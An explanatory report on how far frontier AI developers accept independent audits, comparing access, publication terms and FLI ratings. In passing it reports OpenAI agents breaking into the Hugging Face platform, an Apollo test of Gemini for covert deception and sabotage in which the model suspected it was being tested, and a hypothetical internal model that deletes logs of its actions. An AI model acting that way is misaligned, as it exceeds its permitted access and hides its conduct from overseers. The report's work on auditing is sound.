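# Why AI developers differ in accepting outside assessment, and how one developer's failure can harm the rest

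## What does outside assessment of an AI developer involve?

In an outside assessment, an organisation independent of an AI developer examines the developer's models, safeguards or internal practices. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them before release and publish some of the results, usually in a document called a system card. Some also let outsiders run tests, and a few have opened confidential records to them. Company accounts and aircraft have been subject to outside checks for decades, but in AI the practice is new and mostly voluntary. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit.

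*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with nearly fifty authors, is the fullest attempt at a common vocabulary for outside assessment. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, had just founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, so they stand to gain from more auditing. That is a reason for some caution about the proposal's recommendations, but hardly about its definitions.

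### The terms

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. This threshold rises as the best systems improve, so a company that stopped improving its models would eventually fall below it. A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains such systems from scratch or adds substantially to what they can do, for example through further training or by connecting them to new tools. A firm that only builds a customer-service product on another company's model does not count.

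The authors chose capability over a simpler measure, such as computing power, because capability bears more directly on risk. They concede that this misses some cases, because a narrow system might be dangerous in one field and still score badly on general tests. They also write mainly about closed-weight models, whose weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) the company does not publish. Anyone can test a model with published weights without asking permission, which removes much of the problem of access, but the developer's internal practices are still as hidden as any other developer's.

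Third-party assessment is the broadest term and covers any examination of a developer's systems or practices by an independent organisation. Part of that work is evaluation, which means measuring or analysing something, such as how often a model produces working code for a cyberattack. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, for instance that the company ran a particular test before release and delayed the launch when the model failed it. An audit is a more formal, systematic third-party assessment against stated claims or standards, and it uses non-public information.

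Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing, as they fully define it, did not yet exist. But they counted the evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models as one of the first audits at the lowest level of their scale. Verification was also scarce, partly because companies had made few claims precise enough to check.

Developers tend to use these words more narrowly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outsiders who check the developer's own results, try different methods on the same question, or provide expertise and extra staff. The developer decides when to involve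 them and how deeply, and the document does not cover auditing. An assessor on these terms works much like a consultant. Brundage and colleagues have in mind the much more demanding job of producing findings that a sceptical outsider could rely on.

### Who does the assessing

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the most prominent of the government bodies. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier AI systems are. According to Brundage and colleagues, it has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has substantially fewer resources. Both have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. The UK and US also belong to the ten-member International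 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

Among the non-profits, METR studies what AI systems can do when they act on their own, and SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which a group of evaluators set up in December 2025. AEF-1 covers issues such as conflicts of interest and limits on an evaluator's access.

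Apollo Research, which looks for deception in models, is no longer a non-profit, though it is often listed as one. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social mission, and that it had taken money from investors to sell tools for monitoring AI agents. It gave growing demand as the reason and reserved board seats for directors who are allowed to put the mission first. Still, it might sell tools to a developer whose models it also judges, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep such business strictly separate from their audits.

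Ordinary commercial assurance is far larger and older than the specialised assessment of frontier AI. Leading developers hire firms to attack their networks in controlled tests and to certify their information security against established standards. These certificates are useful, but they do not cover whether a model will help a stranger make a weapon. Brundage and colleagues guess that only a few hundred people work full-time on the specialised assessment. Their employers rely on philanthropy, public money and, in some cases, fees from the developers they assess.

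### What a developer can grant or withhold

A developer that agrees to outside assessment still has to decide how much the assessor may see, how much of the company the work covers, what the assessor may publish, and whether the developer owes anyone a response. It can be generous on one of these without being generous on the rest.

An assessor with black-box access can send the model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers. White-box access extends to the model's weights and internal activity. A developer may also share training data, logs, or a version of the model without its usual refusals. The version without refusals is important because a tester cannot find out what a model knows about pathogens if it declines every question about them.

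Besides the model, an assessment can cover board minutes, records of computing use and interviews with staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, considers people the most important source. He argued that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask gets no further than one with nothing. Brundage and colleagues found that assessors rarely get more than a few weeks to work, and often only days, typically just before launch. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

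An assessment's scope determines how far a reader can generalise from a good result. In an assessment dated October 2026, Apollo Research tested one model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, for covert actions, strategic deception and the ability to sabotage AI research. Apollo found less misbehaviour than in earlier models, but was less confident in that finding because Argon was much more likely than they were to say that it might be being tested. Even a perfect result would not have shown how well the company protects its model weights or what its staff do with unreleased models.

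Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing conclusions about the whole from an assessment of one part, and they describe several ways this can happen. An auditor may examine the flagship product and miss a riskier internal system. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that are safe alone may be unsafe in combination, and a company may protect its public service well but its model weights poorly. They conclude that auditors should treat the company as the main unit of analysis, even when an audit covers only part of it.

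Outside testers' freedom to publish usually depends on a private contract, and some system cards do not name the testers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes that evaluators disclose as much as they can by default, but developers want exceptions. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and giving them the right to publish. Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that redaction would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

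A duty to respond would require the developer to act on the findings by repairing the fault, delaying the release, or at least answering in writing. Existing proposals include little on this point. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to include recommendations and a record of the company's objections, and they want a certificate to lapse once the system has changed materially, but none of this would require a repair. Developers do sometimes act on findings voluntarily. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, which is the company's own account, credits testing by CAISI and UK AISI with concrete improvements to its systems.

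### Two meanings of "independently tested"

Imagine two developers, Alder and Birch. Alder gives an evaluator ten days with its new model through the same interface customers use, with all safeguards switched on. The contract forbids publication without Alder's consent, and the system card mentions "external experts" in one line. Birch gives an evaluator five months to work with a version of the model without safeguards, read the records of the release decision and interview staff in several departments. The evaluator publishes its own report, and Birch has promised to answer every recommendation within sixty days.

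Suppose each company also runs an unreleased model for its own engineers, and this model sometimes deletes logs of its actions. Alder's evaluator cannot find out that the model exists. Birch's evaluator hears about it from an engineer in the third month and asks for the records. Both companies can truthfully announce that independent experts tested their AI before launch, and a customer comparing the announcements would find no difference.

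### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale to show that difference. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, and the levels differ in how much the reader has to take on trust. They do not grade the developer's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the reader still takes on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
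|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from outside, some reasoning traces, a few documents and interviews | Most of what the company states about itself | Achievable; early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the models' workings, versions without safeguards, decision records, staff in several departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with work on trade-secret protection and common methods |
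| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, and any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works, the hardware is sound and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with heavy investment |

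The biggest change is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but a company that set out to hide a training run would probably succeed. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, though the authors accept that a reader who expected the company to exploit every gap in the audit would not rely on it when the stakes were very high. They designed AAL-4 for that reader. It is modeled on arms-control treaties and could be used for a possible agreement between the United States and China.

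They recommended at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI and wanted the most advanced companies to aim for AAL-2 soon. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that costs would rise from about $1 million for AAL-2 to several million dollars a year for the higher levels, though they call these figures very uncertain. Alder's ten-day assessment would not reach even AAL-1, since its evaluator saw one version of the model and nothing confidential. Birch's audit would come close to AAL-2.

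Practice has moved closer to Birch's proposal since it appeared. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluators had received. METR's access included the most capable internal models at all four companies, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

### Weak links, spillovers and free riding

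A weak link is a developer whose poor safety or poor assurance raises the risk to the whole industry or the public. Brundage and colleagues use the term both when a developer endangers the public and when its incidents reflect badly on every AI company. A developer that lets in no outside assessors has poor assurance but may still be careful, though outsiders have little means of telling.

A spillover is the effect of one firm's incident on firms that had no part in it. Rivals may lose customers along with the firm at fault (a contagion effect) or gain the customers it loses (a competitive effect).

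Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit without paying for it. If audits make people more willing to trust AI in general, a developer that refuses to be audited also benefits from that trust, and saves the several hundred thousand dollars that even an AAL-1 audit would cost.

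## Which developers accept outside assessment, and how far?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all let named outsiders test their models, usually before release, and all four have given METR access to confidential records. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has agreed to government testing but named no independent evaluator in the documentation for its Grok 4.1 model. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published nothing to suggest that independent organisations test their models before launch. Even at the most open companies, evaluators usually get two or three weeks with a nearly finished model, under a contract that gives the company some control over what the evaluators publish.

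### What has changed since 2024

In 2024 AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's website tracking AI companies' safety practices, found that outside evaluators had much less access to models than many people assumed. METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. Google DeepMind had shared a model with UK AISI before release, but only minimally, and had paid several outside groups to test Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks. Companies did more red-teaming, in which a few experts each spend perhaps ten hours trying to make a model misbehave. Stein-Perlman did not count this as evaluation because specialist evaluators bring tests they may have spent thousands of hours building.

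Government testing expanded first. Anthropic and OpenAI reached agreements with CAISI, the US testing body, in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and specialists from other parts of government can take part in the testing, including in classified settings. These agreements allow testing before release, but they don't show that CAISI tested any particular model, and many of the results stay private.

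Access for non-government evaluators widened later, and in METR's work with Anthropic it widened within months. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it could query the model through Anthropic's programming interface and had a small amount of extra information from the company. METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks, which were not hard enough to find the limit of the model's abilities. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, METR (2026) also received the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten business days to test the model and could read the model's reasoning during that time.

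Between August and October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team saw performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to its unreleased models.

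Anthropic kept the right to redact any non-public information and used that right heavily. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had negotiated the right to tell readers when an important finding depended on redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

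The team also wrote METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it read a private version of Anthropic's August report. The review is closer to an audit than a capability test is, because METR checked Anthropic's own argument about risk against confidential evidence.

Amodei's September promise to embed evaluators at Anthropic would make such access routine. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, reports that the evaluators would get desks, access badges and a view of the company's training and safety procedures. They would also be free to publish what access they had received or lacked. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea within hours, though neither had at that point made the same commitment. The METR assessment suggests that even under this arrangement a company could leave the evaluators'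 conclusions unchanged but withhold most of the reasons for them, so readers would have to trust the evaluators' judgement.

### The developers compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides the widest comparison of outside testing. The institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes these grades twice a year. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. The table below combines its findings with later assessments and the CAISI agreements. The evaluators column names the model because outside evaluation can vary from one release to the next.

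| Developer | Government testing before release | Named independent evaluators | Review of the organisation | Voluntary pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CAISI agreement since 2024; UK AISI tests | METR and UK AISI (Mythos 5.2, November 2026) | METR's *Frontier Risk Report*; METR's 11-week assessment and risk report review | Own safety framework, with outside reviews of risk reports; promise to embed evaluators |
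| OpenAI | CAISI agreement since 2024; CAISI and UK AISI tests | Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, plus CAISI and UK AISI (GPT-5.5, spring 2026) | METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Own safety framework, with room to adjust if rivals behave differently |
| Google DeepMind | CAISI agreement since May 2026 | Apollo Research (Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026); also Dreadnode and Vaultis (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Own safety framework; earlier pause commitments now void in effect |
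| Meta | No public evidence for Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and five other firms (Muse Spark, spring 2026) | METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Own safety framework; pause commitments weakened |
| xAI (SpaceX) | CAISI agreement since May 2026 | None named (Grok 4.1, November 2025) | No public evidence by June 2026 | Own safety framework, with no audit or oversight body |
| Microsoft | CAISI agreement since May 2026 | Not rated by FLI | Not rated by FLI | Not rated by FLI |
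| DeepSeek | No CAISI agreement; subject to Chinese rules | No public evidence (V4) | No public evidence by June 2026 | No framework of its own; some credit for signing general commitments |
| Alibaba | No CAISI agreement; subject to Chinese rules | No public evidence (Qwen 3.5 Max) | No public evidence by June 2026 | No framework of its own; some credit for signing general commitments |
| Amazon, Safe Superintelligence, Moonshot | Not among the companies in the CAISI announcements | Not rated by FLI | Not rated by FLI | Not rated by FLI |

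"Not rated" should not count against a company. FLI chose companies mainly by their place on a public leaderboard in April 2026, so a developer could be missing for reasons unrelated to its openness. Safe Superintelligence is unusual because its founders, who include OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, set it up in 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until they had built a superintelligent system. Testing before release would do little to reduce risk while a company follows such a plan, because the risk would come from models that only its own staff can use.

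The number of named evaluators is also a poor guide to openness. For Claude Opus 4.7, released in spring 2026, UK AISI was the only outside tester FLI could identify, and one of FLI's reviewers wrote that Anthropic had a "minimal external footprint". Later that year, Anthropic reported that UK AISI had tested Claude Opus 5 on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The system card for Mythos 5.2, discussed by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has results from both METR and UK AISI.

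Meta had the longest list, with eight firms, but they did quite different jobs. Apollo Research looked for deception and loss of control, and Irregular tested hacking ability. Others, including the accountancy and consulting firm Deloitte, helped Meta with tasks such as working out how an attacker might misuse biology. Such help is useful, but it is closer to advice than to a judgement on the company.

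### The terms of a typical test

OpenAI and Google DeepMind told FLI that their longest continuous period of outside access before release was between two and three weeks. Both let evaluators send more queries than ordinary customers can, up to a limit. OpenAI and Meta supplied versions of their models that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind switched off the safety filters relevant to each evaluator's field, but this may not have removed refusals the model learned in training. OpenAI went further with UK AISI, sharing prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and the reasoning of its monitoring models.

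A company can use a new model internally well before customers get it. OpenAI said that outsiders finished their tests only after a period of broad internal use, so staff relied on the model during that period without independent findings. Meta completed its outside tests before broad internal use began. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify the order for the models in the index. Meta's order is clearly better for a developer whose own engineers are the heaviest users of its newest models.

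Developers also differ in whether they pay their assessors. METR does its pre-release work for Anthropic without a fee. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and Google DeepMind also pays for evaluators' time. Both companies say that payment never depends on the results. This rules out paying for favourable findings, but assessors who hope to be hired again may still feel pressure to produce them. When asked which evaluators had no financial ties to it, OpenAI listed CAISI, UK AISI and METR, but not Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular.

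The most consistent restriction is on what evaluators can publish. According to contract extracts that OpenAI has released, anything an evaluator discovers by using an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information, and the evaluator needs written approval to publish it. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test the public version and publish without asking, so the restriction applies in the period when a warning could still affect the launch. Google DeepMind writes its own summaries of what evaluators found and has the final say over them. Anthropic told FLI that evaluators could publish after a company review and possible redaction.

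The same company can agree to very different terms within a few weeks. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. METR based the summary on observations from 23 September, made through the programming interface, and on some information from the company. The 11-week assessment, under way at the same time, drew on far more internal information, so METR refers readers to it for a broader view.

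A company can also make a small test look larger when citing it. In the September system card for its 5.1 models, Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI research to be low and added that METR's external testing had produced consistent findings. METR (2026) wrote of a similar ten-day test of Claude Opus 5.5 the same month that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A reader of the system card could easily take the testing cited there as an independent check of that kind.

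Bug bounties reward outsiders who find and report faults, so they reach people whom no developer would think of hiring. In spring 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single method of getting GPT-5.5 to answer all five questions in a biology set. Anthropic's private programme offered up to $35,000 for a comparable discovery. Participants in both had to sign confidentiality agreements. Google's programme was open to almost anyone and paid up to $20,000. xAI paid for conventional security flaws but excluded the behaviour of its models, which is what a specialist in AI safety would want to test. FLI found no public programme at DeepSeek or Alibaba.

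### The comparative ratings

FLI sent the companies a survey, added what it could find in public documents, and passed the evidence to seven experts in AI and its governance. The experts graded each company from A+ to F in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The 37 indicators had no fixed weights, so each expert decided what mattered most. FLI then averaged the grades.

Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The Chinese developer Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33) received failing grades. FLI's results table and the news site Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) give OpenAI a C overall, but one passage in the index gives it a C+, so differences between neighbouring grades deserve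 little attention.

FLI's closest measure of outside assessment is its risk assessment grade, which combines independent reviews, outside tests before release and bug bounties with three kinds of internal testing.

| Developer | Risk assessment grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D- | F |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
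| Alibaba | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Even the top-ranked developers received modest grades. On the scale that FLI gave its experts, a B means limited external review and a C means "little external input". The experts ranked OpenAI first in this area, partly for the variety of its outside testers. They also complained that almost no company obtained a properly independent review of its safety tests, and that some of the testing was less independent because developers paid for it.

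FLI's evidence sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies under independent reviews of a company's own dangerous-capability tests. Yet METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which used confidential information from four of them, came out about two weeks before FLI stopped collecting evidence. This is probably because the indicator concerns the tests of one flagship model, while METR studied something broader. A rating organised around flagship models can easily miss an examination of the company itself, which is arguably more valuable.

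Such ratings also age quickly. The evidence on xAI comes from a model card dated November 2025. The evidence on Anthropic predates both METR's 11 weeks at the company and four METR reports on new models. An index compiled in December 2026 would have to judge Anthropic's outside assessment quite differently, and perhaps other developers' too.

The deeper weakness is that FLI depends on public documents. It acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims, has to assume that their official reports are truthful, and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Much of the detail about contracts and access comes from those answers, so the other four lost the chance to show any good practice they had not already published. Relying on companies' own accounts may also favor those with skilled communications teams.

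Some of FLI's choices are also open to dispute. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators reward companies for answering FLI's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence. A developer could accept thorough audits and still disagree with that statement. In its summary, FLI credits Meta with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but its evidence sheet describes a programme limited to privacy and security problems. These problems make the finer rankings unreliable, but they don't overturn the large gap between the top three companies and the bottom five, which fits the evidence on outside testing.

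FLI points to other ratings with narrower aims. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, ranks companies' safety frameworks and updated its ranking in July 2026. This ranking, too, is based on what companies choose to publish.

### Published weights and testing without consent

DeepSeek, Moonshot and several other developers have published the weights of many of their models. Anyone with suitable computers can run these models, remove their safeguards, and report the results. Evaluators can begin on the day of release, whereas they might wait months for permission from a closed developer. They also don't have to sign anything, so no contract makes their findings confidential.

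One problem with outside assessment of open-weight models is timing. Unless the developer has arranged earlier tests, evaluators get the model at the same time as the public. If they find a serious problem, they can warn users and perhaps influence the next model, but the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. With a closed model, the company can at least add a filter or withdraw the service.

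Outside assessment is also limited by the equipment and skill it requires. Before releasing its open-weight model, gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to train it further until it became dangerous in biology or cybersecurity, to find out whether a malicious user could do the same. It asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks, but not to repeat the experiments. Few organisations other than the large AI companies can run such tests themselves. The reviewers' advice led to changes in the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Evaluators therefore need more than permission, and a developer that publishes its weights may still have to help them if it wants a convincing test of the worst case.

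Publishing a model's weights reveals very little about the company that developed it. An outsider with a copy of a DeepSeek model can measure how often it helps with a cyberattack, but cannot find out whether the company ran that test before launch, what managers did with the result, how well the company protects its unreleased models, or what those models are doing on its internal systems.

Alibaba's FLI grades show how far evidence from outside tests can diverge from evidence the company discloses. The experts gave Alibaba a C- on current harms, where outsiders' benchmark results count for a good deal. This was the same grade as Z.ai's and a little better than Meta's, and one expert called Alibaba's benchmark performance stronger than expected. Alibaba received an F on risk assessment, which depends on what the company reveals about its own testing. Outsiders cannot tell from running its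 models whether it does much more testing than it describes or very little.

### Do Chinese developers lag?

The public record supports the claim that Chinese developers lag behind the leading American ones in voluntary outside testing, but the evidence is uneven. Z.ai, the only Chinese company to answer FLI's survey, said it had commissioned no external testing before releasing its GLM-5 model. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not reply, and FLI found no public mention of such tests for either, which is weaker evidence. None of the three has published its own safety framework.

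Nationality only partly explains these differences. Mistral, which is based in the European Union, where AI regulation is among the most demanding in the world, also had no public record of outside tests and came last overall. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, scored higher than xAI. The widest gap in the overall scores separates Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from the rest, which include the American companies Meta and xAI.

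Comparisons based on voluntary testing also tend to favour countries where testing is mostly voluntary. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion. According to FLI's summary, other Chinese rules require protecting users' data, putting visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and storing identifying information in the files. A Chinese developer can therefore face official scrutiny that never appears in a system card, so a table of named evaluators may list none for a model that someone outside the company has examined.

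An official assessment of this kind, however, covers influence on public opinion, privacy and labelling, whereas METR and SecureBio examine whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or would resist its operators' control. Outsiders also cannot judge how thorough the official tests were unless the authorities publish the results. FLI tried to correct for the difference between legal systems by giving its experts a guide to the Chinese rules. The experts gave the companies some credit for operating under those rules but criticised them for deferring to government guidance, which the index describes as "complete passivity" on the most extreme risks.

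The CAISI column has a similar bias. NIST lists a clear understanding of international AI competition among the aims of its agreements, and some testing takes place in classified settings. A Chinese company would have obvious reasons not to give such a body its unreleased models, and its own government might well object. It would be fairer to ask whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot lets any independent organisation, Chinese or foreign, examine its models and practices and publish the findings. By June 2026, FLI had found no public sign that DeepSeek or Alibaba allowed this.

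## What does a developer gain or lose by letting assessors in?

A developer that lets assessors in spends money and staff time and gives up some secrecy. In return it may get a safer product, easier sales, a stronger defence in court, more say over future rules and an advantage in hiring. How much these benefits are worth varies a great deal between companies.

### The gains

Outsiders can find faults while the developer can still fix them cheaply. A company's own testers know the product well, but they share its assumptions and work to its launch date, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. An outside team has less reason to care about the launch date. If it has tested several companies' models, it can also reuse methods that worked on other models. Outside testing is most valuable to developers with many users, for whom a fault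 quickly becomes an expensive incident, and to those with few safety specialists, although the latter probably also have more faults they would not want published.

Business and government customers rarely have the skill to test a frontier model themselves. If a credible assessor has already examined it, a bank or hospital can rely on that work instead of commissioning its own. That makes the model easier to sell, especially in regulated industries. A developer that earns its revenue from consumers or advertising gains much less, because someone who uses a free chatbot to plan a holiday is unlikely to read a system card, and advertisers care mainly about audience size. Even business customers reward assessment only if they can tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one.

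After an accident, a court may have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. Nobody has settled what that means for frontier AI, so a company would like to show that it consulted competent outsiders beforehand and followed their advice. Brundage and colleagues list such evidence among the benefits of auditing. The evidence should matter most to a rich company with many users in a country where people sue readily. But it helps only a company that acted on the advice. If a report warned of the fault and the company ignored the warning and launched, the report would be some of the strongest evidence a plaintiff could have.

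Early practice also influences later law, because the access and disclosure that companies already accept affect what regulators can realistically demand. A developer that hosts evaluators can offer its own arrangement as the template, as Anthropic has done in some detail. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's proposed rules would give covered developers six months to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER act, a bipartisan House bill that would require embedded evaluators. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Companies of this size have policy staff and easy access to legislators. A small developer would have little influence however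 many assessors it admitted, and a Chinese one would have even less in Washington.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says that "almost without fail" those companies then take more interest in it. He is a chief executive describing his own company, and he gives no figures, but his account is plausible in a labour market where the best researchers can choose their employer. Once every company had copied a practice, it would no longer attract recruits to any particular one.

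Recruitment should matter most where staff already worry about the dangers of AI. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out rationally how to do the most good, have taken jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. FLI's experts also graded these three companies highest. Developers can also lose staff. Ough presents Amodei's promise to embed evaluators as a response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Former colleagues had echoed Coxon's warnings about human extinction.

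### The losses

An assessor who understands a developer's work well enough to judge it could also help a competitor. Knowing how much computing power a training run used, or which experiments failed, might save a rival a lot of time. The risk is greater when one assessor works for several companies, as METR did when it examined confidential information from four of them for a single report. Brundage and colleagues suggest vetting auditors and dividing the most sensitive material among them. The leading developer has the most to protect, so it does best by letting assessors see a great deal and publish little. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment had roughly that result.

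Delay can cost far more than the assessor's fee. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year. Holding it back for two weeks would postpone about $38 million of revenue, more than sixty times the highest estimate for an AAL-1 audit. The company loses little if customers wait, but some may leave for good if a rival launches during those two weeks. The pressure to avoid delay is greatest on companies in close competition. Developers currently avoid most of the delay by keeping outside tests short.

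Assessors also take up the time of staff who answer their questions, prepare special versions of the model and check drafts for secrets. These are often the senior safety and security people who are busiest before a launch. Anthropic could spare about 15 employees for interviews with METR. In a company with a safety team of five, the same exercise might stop most other safety work for weeks.

An assessor's written findings can also be used against the developer. METR agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator could ask Anthropic to explain that finding, and a plaintiff could quote it. No one could make a similar finding about a company that has set no threshold or has never let an outsider read its records. The risk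 is greatest for developers that have published precise safety commitments and operate where courts and regulators can enforce them.

Letting assessors in can also bring bad publicity that a more closed developer avoids. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, so the public knows a good deal about how OpenAI's agents behaved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A developer that lets no investigators in may have had a similar incident that never made headlines. It loses this advantage if outsiders treat its silence as a bad sign, which economic theory gives some reason to expect.

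### Do companies behave as these incentives suggest?

If sales to businesses were the main motive, Anthropic, which depends heavily on them, should be among the most open developers, and Meta, which depends on advertising, among the least. Anthropic fits this pattern but gives a different reason. "We want to be publicly accountable for the decisions we're making," the company wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It said it could not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It also announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were working as evaluators too.

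The type of customer explains Anthropic's willingness to let assessors in quite well, but it explains the other developers' choices rather poorly. Eight outside firms worked on Meta's Muse Spark model and METR saw the company's confidential information, though few of Meta's users or advertisers would have noticed if they hadn't. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has spoken of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Google also earns most of its money from advertising, yet Google DeepMind received the same risk assessment grade as Anthropic. Alibaba sells AI to businesses through its cloud service but has no public record of outside tests.

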